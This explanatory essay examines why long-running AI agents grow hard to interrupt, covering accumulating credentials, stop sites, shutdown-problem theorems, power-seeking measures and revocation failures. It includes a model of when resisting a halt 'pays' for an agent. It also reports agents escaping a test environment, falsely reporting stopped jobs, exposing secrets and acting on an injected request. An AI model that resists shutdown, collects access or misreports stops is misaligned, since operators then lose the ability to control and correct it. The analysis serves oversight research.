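# How access, resources and dependence make long-running AI agents harder to interrupt

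## What does a long-running AI agent hold, and where can it be stopped?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. It can edit files, query databases and send messages without waiting for a person to request each step. Vendors now sell agents for open-ended jobs that can run for weeks or months. Over that time, an agent tends to accumulate passwords, permissions and computing resources, and people tend to start relying on its output.

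Someone may eventually need to interrupt a long-running agent. An interruption is an authorised order to pause, halt, modify or replace an agent, together with the steps that carry out the order. The reason may be routine, such as a cheaper model becoming available, or urgent, such as the agent corrupting customer records. The things the agent has collected can make the order fail, even if the agent does nothing to oppose it. For example, if a technician overlooks one password or scheduled job, part of the agent keeps working.

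### The parts of an agent

The model only takes in text and produces text. A separate piece of conventional software, the agent program, reads the model's output and turns it into actions. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model outputs a request, and the email goes out only if the program that holds the mail account executes that request. Likewise, if a model's output objects to its own shutdown, the objection has no effect until a program acts on it. In a real deployment, several programs share this role, including the one that drives the model and the connectors that reach outside services. "Agent program" here refers to all of them.

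Besides the model and the program, an agent has several other parts, most of which agent products have gained since 2022. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares today's agents with computer operating systems and describes how these parts fit together. The program runs a loop in which it feeds the result of each action back to the model, which then produces the next action. Tools are the operations the model can use, such as reading a file, running a command or calling an outside service. Memory consists of notes and files that the agent writes in one session and loads in a later one. Scheduled jobs start work at set times with nobody present. Sub-agents are additional workers that the main agent starts to handle pieces of a task in parallel.

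A credential is a password, key or token that lets a program use an account or service. An agent's credentials determine whose data and money it can affect through the kinds of action its tools allow.

How these parts share authority matters to anyone who later wants to revoke it. Li and colleagues argue that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user whose machine the agent is on. They searched current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 65 missing. Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as resource quotas and the separation of more trusted from less trusted code. In tests on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), they also found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions, so broad permissions given to the main agent also apply to every sub-agent it starts.

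### An invented example: nine months of billing

Imagine a company with 60,000 customers that has to leave an old billing system for a new one. It expects the move to take nine months and gives the job to an agent. On day 1 the agent holds:

- an account with a model provider, with a monthly spending limit;
- one rented server at a cloud operator, where the agent program runs;
- a read-only login to the old billing database;
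- a login to an empty test copy of the new system;
- write access to one store of program code;
- a chat channel to the project lead in the finance department;
- a memory folder that contains the project brief and nothing else;
- one scheduled job, a nightly status report;
- permission to run up to three sub-agents at a time.

With its current access, the agent cannot write to customers or move payments. Five clerks still send every invoice through the old system. If the finance director switched the agent off now, the company would lose only a status report.

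### How long agents work unattended

Nine months is a long time compared with the tasks researchers use to test agents. The usual measure is the "time horizon" developed by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, that a model completes half the time. A ten-hour horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person ten hours, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run before somebody has to check on it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people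 far longer, and some of the abilities they measured are still growing exponentially.

METR's trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of ten hours could mean anything from a little over 4 hours to 23.

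The figure is also lower for messier work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compares estimates derived from METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. Models are particularly weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models had improved within a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it.

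A company can still run an agent for nine months. A billing migration consists of many smaller tasks, many of which would take a person well under a day, and the agent's memory and schedules carry the project from one task to the next. But the evidence suggests that errors will occur along the way and create occasions to interrupt the agent.

Products built for this kind of continuity are already on general sale. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each runs on a separate cloud computer with a web browser, and users can link it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). In December 2026, OpenAI opened the product to ordinary subscribers worldwide and switched it on by default for large business customers. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, says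 a dot takes on "ongoing responsibilities". According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent may do on its own and can pause it at any time.

### Six places to stop a running agent

Perez counts at least six places where someone can halt an agent, and finds that halting it at any one of them leaves something else running. The table follows Perez's account. The "deployer" is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in this case the billing company.

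| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider | The model generates nothing further | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
| Tool interfaces | Deployer | The program loses a tool or service | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere; the model still serves other callers |
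| The model's servers | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | The processors become unavailable | Present controls govern who may buy chips, not what running chips do |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment goes dark | Everything the agent has changed elsewhere |

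Suppose in the sixth month the finance director orders a halt late one evening, while the agent is moving a batch of customers to the new system and notifying them by email. The company directly controls two places where the agent can be stopped: the tool interfaces and the program's server.

The company can revoke the agent's credentials at the tool interfaces. This is effective because the agent program is conventional software. Perez points out that once the mail service rejects its password, the program cannot use that account, whatever the model produces. But each revocation blocks only one account. After an error from the mail service, the program may try again through the billing system's own mailer. This requires no hostile intent, since software routinely retries after errors. The company can therefore fully halt the agent this way only if it has a complete list of what the agent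 can reach.

Shutting down the server ends the loop but not the jobs that the agent has set up on other firms' machines, so a billing run scheduled inside the new system will still start at midnight. A message confirming the stop may also be wrong. Li and colleagues found that the identifier an agent gives to a background task can refer to a wrapper around the process instead of the process itself, so the agent can report the task as stopped while the process keeps running. Pausing a run is even harder, because none of the five widely used agent systems they surveyed documents a way to suspend a run and resume it later from the same point. The checkpoints these systems offer rewind code and conversation to an earlier state.

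The other four sites belong to someone else. The model provider can end generation or stop answering the company's requests. Either way, the company sees much the same result: the program's calls to the model go unanswered, while the new billing system works through the 4,000 notices it has already received. Controls on running chips are mostly proposals. Perez cites designs for processors that would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation, but today's export rules cover who acquires the hardware. Cutting the electricity is the bluntest measure, and it can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators would need to reconstruct what the agent did.

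Perez does not present the six places to intervene as a complete list or as a sequence for shutdown. When a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, the channel they used to communicate turned out to be another place to intervene. Coordination is the harder problem, because stopping an agent effectively may require action in several places at once, and the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers. A product like Dots makes this somewhat easier because one company supplies both the model and the computer the agent works on. The customer can pause the agent and disconnect its apps, but has to trust the supplier for the rest.

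### What no halt undoes

Some of an agent's effects lie beyond all six sites. Perez calls these the blind spot of stopping. They include messages already sent, orders already placed, payments already made, entries in calendars and databases, and records already changed, even in systems that the deployer owns. Perez notes that after a stop, pending actions continue and completed changes remain.

Even if the billing company halts the agent perfectly at 10 p.m., the day's mistakes remain. If the agent charged 900 customers twice that afternoon, the charges stand until someone refunds them. A refund is a new action that requires a person or program with access to the payment system and some idea of which charges were wrong. The halt may also interrupt the migration halfway, leaving part of the batch in the old system, part in the new one, and a few customers in both. European law requires that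 high-risk AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define one. Whether a half-finished migration is in a safe state depends on which site the company stopped first and what it preserved in the process.

So speed matters as well as completeness, because each hour between the order to stop and when the last revocation takes effect adds to the repair work. The agent's own notes may be the best record of what needs repairing, and a company that wipes the server to make sure the agent has stopped can lose them.

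### Access, resources and dependence

These problems are small on day 1, when the agent has three logins to company systems, one server and no customers to write to. All three will grow over the next nine months.

Access is the set of accounts and permissions the agent can use. It will need write access to the new billing system, then to customer email, then to payments. Each grant will have a sensible reason, and staff seldom withdraw old ones, so permissions accumulate. Security specialists call this privilege creep. Every new credential is one more that the company must revoke to stop the agent at the tool interfaces.

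Resources are the computing power and money the agent can use. To run tests on 60,000 accounts, it needs more servers, a higher spending limit and more sub-agents. This increases the number of machines where part of the work can continue or restart after the company shuts down the first one.

Dependence is the extent to which the company would lose output, knowledge or service if the agent stopped. It changes nothing at the six sites. But by the eighth month, the five clerks may have moved to other jobs, and the agent may have the only record of why 2,000 accounts carry a manual correction. On day 1, a halt would have meant losing a status report. The finance director can still order one, but it could now prevent any invoices from going out on Monday.

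## How does the ability to resist interruption differ from the reason to resist?

By the eighth month, the billing agent can move payments and write to customers, and it runs on several servers. The finance director can't tell from this whether it would try to resist an order to stop. That depends on what the agent is working towards and whether stopping would get in the way. What an agent can do and what it has reason to do can change separately. Granting it another login changes only what it can do, while a new version of the model might pursue the same task more persistently with the same logins.

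An agent's ability to resist is the chance that it would succeed if it tried to defeat an interruption. Even an agent that never tries has some of this ability. It depends on the model's skill, the agent's accounts and machines, and how quickly the company can shut them down.

An agent's incentive to resist interruption is how much better continuing would serve its goals than complying would. An agent can have goals in this sense without having feelings. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) uses "wants" as shorthand for how an agent acts. A chess program, for example, acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

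### Four versions of the billing agent

The table shows how four versions of the agent might respond to the same halt order.

| Version of the agent | Incentive to resist | Ability to resist | What happens after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, with instructions to finish the migration whatever happens | Yes | Almost none | The model may object, but the agent stops when the company shuts down its only server |
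| Month 8, treats a halt order as the end of its job | None | Considerable | The agent makes no attempt to continue, but a forgotten scheduled job may still run |
| Month 8, with instructions to finish whatever happens | Yes | Considerable | The agent may try to continue, and forgotten jobs may run as well |
| Day 1, treats a halt order as the end of its job | None | Almost none | The agent stops, though the nightly status report may still go out |

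The cooperative agent in month 8 can still keep running after the order through a passive failure, such as an overlooked credential or job. Removing the incentive to resist doesn't prevent such failures, but reducing the agent's access makes them less common and lowers the chance that deliberate resistance would succeed.

The table also shows that an agent that can't resist and an agent that has no reason to resist both stop when told, which makes a record of obedience hard to interpret. Tests can also miss resistance that happens before a shutdown request is sent. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a set of shutdown tests, measures whether agents comply once a request arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would score as fully compliant, according to the paper's discussion of limitations.

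### Thornley's "powerful agents"

Thornley compares two systems. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. "Robot" is an imaginary agent that has a goal, knows people could shut it down, and can interfere, perhaps by disabling its off-switch. Whether Robot stops therefore depends partly on its goal.

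Thornley calls agents like Robot "powerful", meaning only that they can interfere with people's ability to shut them down. This differs from being intelligent, since a mediocre model with the right login could be powerful in this sense while a brilliant one with no tools might not be.

The shutdown problem is to design a powerful agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In Thornley's model, the ability to resist is part of the set-up. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. It can try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability. If g is 0.8 and f is 0.3, trying to prevent the pressing averts five of every eight shutdowns that would otherwise happen. If f equals g, trying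 to prevent it has no effect, so the agent has no ability to resist.

Thornley then proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed and meets six conditions. For example, it must think at least one step ahead, have consistent preferences, and be indifferent to tampering itself.

A designer might try to avoid this by making the agent indifferent to being shut down, but Thornley shows that such indifference is fragile. In one example, an agent whose job is to discover facts can have a short run or a long one, and can find from zero to five facts in either. That gives 36 ways of pairing a short run with a long one. If the agent prefers more facts to fewer in runs of equal length, and can rank every pair of outcomes consistently, it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference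 about when it stops, and so a reason to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button.

These theorems concern the incentive to resist and assume that the agent is able to. A company that prevents the agent from influencing the button avoids the problem without having to determine the agent's goals.

### Measuring power without knowing the goal

A list of an agent's logins and servers doesn't show how much the agent could do with them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent's power in a given situation is how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

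In their notation, s is the agent's situation, R is a goal that assigns a reward to every situation, and V\* is the best total reward the agent could collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E stands for the average over goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front turns a total over time into an average per step.

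A simplified version of their example shows how the measure works. At "Start", the agent can switch off for good or keep running, and if it keeps running, it can settle permanently into outcome A or outcome B.

```
Start ---> Off
  |
  +------> Running ---> A
              |
              +-------> B
```

Each situation gets a random reward between 0 and 1. At Off, the agent receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of Off is 1/2. At Running, the agent can pick whichever of A and B has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the POWER of Running is 2/3. With nine outcomes to choose from, the POWER of Running would be 9/10.

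Power in this sense differs from the ability to resist. An agent with access to payments, email and ten servers has many options, but if the company can revoke everything in one step, its attempt to defeat a halt would almost certainly fail. The measure comes closer to ability when it describes the agent's situation after a halt. If the company has closed every account, the agent is at Off and scores 1/2. If a forgotten login still lets it bring about either of two outcomes, it is effectively at Running and scores 2/3.

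The measure is most useful for comparing an agent with its earlier self. Turner and colleagues prove that if one situation's options include a copy of another's, the first has at least as much power for most ways of assigning rewards. An agent that gains logins without losing any meets this condition, but one that swaps its payment login for an email login may not. Tarsney (2025) proves in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that no measure of power that is useful across goals can rank every set of options. To compare the two logins, the company would need to know something about the agent's goals.

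### Can a motive be inferred from power?

In the graph above, a patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up. Off, A and B are equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for two-thirds of goals. With nine outcomes besides Off, the share is 90%. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise their average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". This is a claim about the agents' incentive to resist, and the phrase "if physically possible" leaves open whether they are able to.

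Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent might not pursue something even if it would help achieve a goal. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An agent may likewise have other goals that outweigh the usefulness of continuing to run.

Thorstad also questions what the count of goals reveals about any particular agent. An agent that values Off at 3, A at 2 and B at 1 will switch off. It would stay on if the values of Off and B were swapped, but the count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those swapped values, and training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad compares this to helping an old woman across the street. A person could commit many crimes against her instead, but the number of possible crimes does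 little to make a decent person more likely to commit one.

In another objection, Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument implies that most agents would choose to go there, because it offers so many options. If so, the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would see that all these states amount to being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. The objection also applies to measuring power, because an analyst can raise a power score just by splitting one outcome into ten.

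Thorstad's remaining objection is that avoiding shutdown is far from disempowering humanity, the conclusion some writers want to reach. The objection matters less for the billing company, because an agent that avoided shutdown would already be a problem.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examined what follows if an agent's desires are random, and found more limited tendencies. Rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. In an online discussion, a critic argued that more control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would seek it early. Gallow replied that an agent with random desires that picks a complete plan at the outset and sticks to it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

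Both can be right. The graph contains three plans: switch off, continue to A, and continue to B. Between any two plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. But two of the three require staying on, so there is a two-in-three chance that the best plan does.

Resisting modification is a separate issue from resisting shutdown, because a modified agent keeps running but with different goals. Gallow's result suggests that agents would tend to protect their current desires. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require them to. An agent with a motive to resist being switched off may therefore have no motive to resist being changed.

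Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that the idea may predict little about an agent unless we know its goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and the billing agent isn't one of them. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that their proofs cover only agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do, and that designers usually try to specify good goals.

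The theorems are therefore weak evidence that a particular agent would resist. The agent's assignment is better evidence. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The billing agent has a known goal rather than a randomly drawn one, because the company has told it to complete a migration, and a halt would leave the migration unfinished.

An agent's incentive to resist depends on what else it cares about and how it interprets the order to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A request to stop can affect an agent similarly. It suggests that continuing may do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

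Thornley doubts that developers can yet rely on training to stop agents from resisting shutdown. An agent trained not to block a shutdown button in one way may learn to avoid only that method. Its aversion may also be too weak to stop it when it has an unusually good opportunity to resist. Thorstad thinks an agent with these flaws is still far from one that would ignore an emphatic warning and cause a catastrophe. In ordinary projects, the stakes are lower and the warnings often less emphatic, so Thornley's doubts carry more weight there.

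### When an attempt pays

Ability and incentive come together when an agent has to choose between complying and resisting. In a simple model, complying is worth 0 to the agent. A successful attempt to resist gains B, which is the incentive to resist. A failed attempt costs C. If the chance of success is q, an attempt is worth on average:

qB − (1 − q)C

This is greater than zero when q exceeds C / (B + C). With B = 1 and C = 9, an agent should resist only if its chance of success is above 90%.

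The billing agent's access can grow while its goals stay the same. If q is 0.05 in the first month, an attempt is worth 0.05 − 8.55 = −8.5. If q reaches 0.6 in the sixth month, an attempt is worth 0.6 − 3.6 = −3. If q reaches 0.92 in the eighth month, the value is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2, and an attempt is worth making for the first time. The numbers are invented, but in this example someone could test the agent in the sixth month, see it comply, and learn little about what it would do two months later.

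A bigger incentive also lowers the threshold. If B rises from 1 to 3 while C stays at 9, the threshold falls from 90% to 75%.

The loss from failure, C, may be much smaller than in this example. If an agent expects to be switched off for good whether it complies or tries to resist and fails, C is 0, and so is the threshold. Thornley's first theorem describes this situation, because once the button is pressed, the outcome is the same whatever the agent did beforehand. A penalty can deter an agent only if complying preserves something that a failed attempt would lose, such as the completion of work it has already done.

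An attempt to resist shutdown can also use up time or computing power, whether or not it succeeds. Thornley shows that this won't always deter the agent. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, it may give up today's 50 facts to avoid being shut down before it finds the 101. More patient agents would give up more. A nine-month migration requires patience, since much of the early work becomes useful only at the end.

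The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking suggests how incentive can also increase ability. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith writes that "power is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives", and argues that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain and keep it, other things equal. Such an agent might request a login because it would be useful in a later conflict with its operators. The value of q in the formula would then depend partly on what the agent had done to raise it.

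Carlsmith's argument for catastrophic risk, as Thorstad sets it out, includes separate claims that some misaligned systems will seek power and that their efforts will grow into the disempowerment of humanity. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second. In the billing company, the agent's ability to resist interruption may grow without the agent seeking power, because staff keep granting it access for good reasons.

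### What the model leaves out

The formula treats the agent as weighing average gains and losses, but real agents may not do this consistently. They can misread an order and resist when it makes no sense to, or comply when resisting would have benefited them. The agent also acts on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. An agent that doesn't know a login has expired might try something that can't work, and one that has forgotten about a second server might give in too early.

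The model also assumes a single choice with fixed values. An agent that complies with a temporary pause may get another chance to resist later, perhaps with better access. The order can also change B. Suppose the agent values continuing at 1 until the finance director calls a halt. It then sees a 20% chance that its work is causing harm, which it would value at −4. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the agent no longer has an incentive to resist. This example puts numbers on Thorstad's point about requests, and it suggests that an order may work better if it gives a reason.

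The model does not cover an agent that gives no weight to avoiding shutdown, because B measures how much an agent would gain by continuing, and this agent has no such gain to measure. This lack of incentive is more robust than a tie between stopping and continuing. In a tie, B is 0 and the threshold is 100%, but a slight improvement in what the agent could achieve by continuing would create an incentive to resist. An agent that gives no weight to how long it runs would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however good either became.

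Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) to train agents with this property. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to extend the game. They learned to choose at random between shorter and longer games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad objects that this can make agents much less useful. If pressing the button gave access to a thousand more coins, such an agent would still choose the short game about half the time. A company that hires an agent for nine months usually wants it to care whether the work gets done. Some of that work may require the agent to keep itself running, for example by renewing a server lease.

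## How does an agent's access grow during a long project?

On day 1, the billing agent holds five credentials: logins to the old database, the test copy and the code store, a key for the model provider, and an account on the chat channel. By the eighth month it holds 40. Staff reached that total without anyone planning it, through a few dozen small decisions that were mostly reasonable and rarely reversed.

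### Privilege creep in the billing project

In the fifth week, the agent has to load 500 sample customers into the new billing system, but its login covers only the empty test copy. The job fails with a permission error late on a Friday. The system's administrator could define a role that allows only this kind of load, but that would take a day. Instead, the administrator takes a minute to assign the ready-made "billing administrator" role, which also lets the agent change any customer record and create further accounts.

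*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how developers tend to give agents a broad set of tools and credentials at the start of a project. Agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, and a narrow grant might block the next job.

An agent that is given a role for a data load may keep that role after the load finishes. When an agent lacks a permission, its work stops and somebody complains, but a permission it no longer needs causes no error that would prompt anyone to review it.

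In the second month, the agent writes a script that repeats the load every night. The script has to log in, so the agent creates a token under its new role and pastes it into the script, which goes into the code repository. If the administrator takes back the role, the token may keep working, depending on how the billing system links tokens to roles. Deleting the script doesn't cancel the token, and the repository keeps old versions of the script, which contain the token.

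In the third month, the agent starts three sub-agents to compare customer balances in the two systems. They only need read access, but they also inherit the main agent's write access. In all 45 runs by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder if and only if its parent could. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worse failure, in which an agent gives a sub-agent a right that the agent itself doesn't have, making the sub-agent a risk before it has done anything.

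In the fourth month, the agent schedules a nightly job to check that the two systems' totals agree during a trial run. The trial ends after three weeks, but the job keeps running with its own token because no one was assigned to stop it.

### How quickly unneeded access builds up

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege creep as a permission staying usable after the last step that justified it. The paper distinguishes this from granting a permission too early, which needs a different remedy.

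In the smallest example, an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message. Each step needs one permission. The table shows how many surplus permissions the agent has at each step under three policies.

| Step | Permission needed | All granted at the start | Granted when needed, then kept | Withdrawn after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Configure | 2 | 1 | 0 |
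| 3 | Send | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total surplus | | 6 | 3 | 0 |

In their notation, A is the set of permissions the agent can use at step t, and P\* is the set it needs at that step. The total surplus adds up what is in A but not in P\*:

surplus = Σ |A(t) \ P\*(t)|

In this example, granting each permission only when the agent needs it halves the surplus, from 6 to 3. The remaining 3, which were also part of the original 6, come entirely from permissions the agent has finished with, so timing grants carefully does not reduce privilege creep.

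If every step needs a new permission and nobody withdraws any, the formula gives a total surplus of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1), or n(n − 1)/2, for n steps. The total is 6 for four steps and 21 for seven, so it grows roughly with the square of the project's length. The number of permissions the agent holds at any one moment grows by only one per step. Both grow more slowly in real projects, which reuse permissions.

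Yu and colleagues replayed 12 short workflows of four to seven steps. The average surplus was 13 when the agent got each permission as needed, 26 when it got every permission for the task at the start, and 117 when it had full access to the simulated system. The workflows are constructed, and the results follow largely from the rules the researchers chose, so the study illustrates the measure more than it shows what happens in companies.

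In a separate test, a small language model handled a simulated mail task. After the approved message had gone out, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing a request to send another message to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still open, and in none of the three where it had expired. The test covered only one workflow, but it shows how a permission that is no longer needed can turn a later mistake into a real action.

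An agent's access can also grow through remembered approvals. Many coding agents ask the user before a risky action and store the answer for next time. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the approval rules of four products and let approvals accumulate over a series of ordinary programming tasks. They then measured how many of the later actions that would have needed the user's approval on a fresh installation would now go ahead without it.

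| Product | What one approval covers later | Later actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% after 1 task |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that calls the same program | 12% after 1 task, 44% after 2, 84% after 64 |
| Codex | Commands that begin the same way | 12% after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | The exact same command | 11% after 64 tasks |

A Goose user who approves actions during one task in effect approves every later action in the test. With Codex or OpenCode, approvals from 64 tasks still don't cover every later action. Codex's approval rule is looser than OpenCode's, but the two agents end up with almost the same access because the result also depends on how much new work resembles old work. A nine-month migration that repeats similar operations would probably have more overlap than these benchmark tasks did.

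Studies of software in actual use also find a lot of excess access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Most such workflows are conventional scripts, but staff grant permissions to agents through similar channels. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent "skills", packages of instructions and code that users install to extend what an agent can do. It confirmed excess privileges in 6,590 of them, just under 10%.

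Agents also sometimes use more authority than a task requires when they have the choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a more limited one would have worked. If the billing agent behaves this way, its activity logs will make the administrator role look necessary.

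An agent's access may grow partly because little software exists for withdrawing its permissions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that the research literature describes ways to grant and check an agent's permissions, but almost none to revoke them while the agent runs or make them expire over time. Agents that start afresh with each task avoid this problem only because their permissions reset.

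These studies are good evidence that excess access is common, but much weaker evidence of how fast it grows inside a company, because none of them followed a deployed agent for months.

### Given, created and found

To withdraw the billing agent's access, the company first has to list it. How hard that is depends on how the agent got each credential. Suppose the 40 in month 8 break down like this:

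| How the agent got access | Credentials | Example | Where a record is likely to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gave it | 22 | The billing administrator role | The administrator's list of grants |
| The agent created it | 12 | The token in the nightly script | The system that issued it, and perhaps the agent's notes |
| The agent came across it | 6 | A payment key in an old log file | No record connects it to the agent |

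An administrator working through the list of grants will find the 22 credentials that staff gave the agent. The 12 that the agent created are harder to revoke, because revoking a credential doesn't necessarily revoke others made with it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists what can remain after the agent's own process ends: credentials passed to others, tasks in queues, scheduled jobs, reservations, and automatic calls that one service makes to another.

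In one example, every check succeeds but the stop still fails. Before the shutdown, an agent places a message in a remote queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's original token, and sees that its process has ended. These checks are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, and a remote worker can still use it to complete the reservation. In a small set of simulated runs, a scheduled action went through in both runs where the operator only cancelled the task and in the one run where the operator only retired the original authority.

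Deleting everything the agent set up would cause other problems. Zhu and Wang point out that a worker the agent used may also serve someone else, under separate and valid permission. At the billing company, the account behind the nightly totals check might by now also supply data for the finance department's monthly report. The administrator has to work out which uses of the account depend on the agent.

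The six credentials the agent came across may not appear on anyone's list. An agent that reads log files, old scripts and configuration files for months is likely to find keys that belong to other people or programs. Nobody authorised the agent to use them, but the payment system accepts a valid key from any program that presents it. Li and colleagues tested three coding agents and found that under all of them, a program could read secrets held by another program running under the same user account. When asked to read such a secret, Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and Claude Code in four of five, while Gemini CLI masked it each time.

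Deleting a file that contains a key may not remove the agent's copy. Li and colleagues found that text from an agent's notes stayed in the session record after they had deleted the notes. Content fetched from elsewhere also remained there after the task in all 15 runs. The dependable remedy is to cancel the key, but the person responsible for it has to know that the agent has seen it.

### Listing and stopping background jobs

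A company can ask an agent program what it has started, but the answer may be wrong. In tests of background jobs that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Claude Code reported a successful stop and removed the job from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

Each product gave the same result in all five runs of the test. By the paper's calculation, the true rate of that result could be as low as 57%, and vendors may change the behaviour in a later version. Codex CLI's result shows that ordinary engineering can make stopping reliable. Claude Code's false report is arguably worse than an error message, because an operator who trusts the report has no reason to look for the surviving process.

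Similar gaps exist in the frameworks that developers use to build their own agents. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested six of these frameworks. In LlamaIndex Workflows, cancelling a run didn't reach work that had moved to a separate thread, and that work took effect afterwards. LangGraph.js acknowledged an abort request, but the action still went through. CrewAI reported that a task had exceeded its time limit only after the task had finished and taken effect. Some combinations did cancel properly, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK with tools written in one common style.

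These failures to stop jobs interact with failures to revoke credentials. A job that continues after the stop still has the token it started with. If the administrator has cancelled that token, the job can do little. But if the token was one of the 12 that the agent created for itself, the administrator may not know it exists.

### The chance of missing one

Suppose the company withdraws the agent's credentials one at a time and has a 2% chance of overlooking each. It catches any given credential with probability 0.98 and catches all n of them with probability 0.98ⁿ. The chance of missing at least one is therefore:

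1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Credentials | Chance of missing at least one | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.4 |
| 40 | 55% | 0.8 |
| 80 | 80% | 1.6 |

The staff are equally careful in every row, but they will probably withdraw all 5 of the credentials the agent has on day 1 and probably miss at least one when it has 40.

The 2% chance of missing any given credential is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The chance of missing at least one of 40 credentials is 18% if the rate is 0.5%, and 87% if it is 5%.

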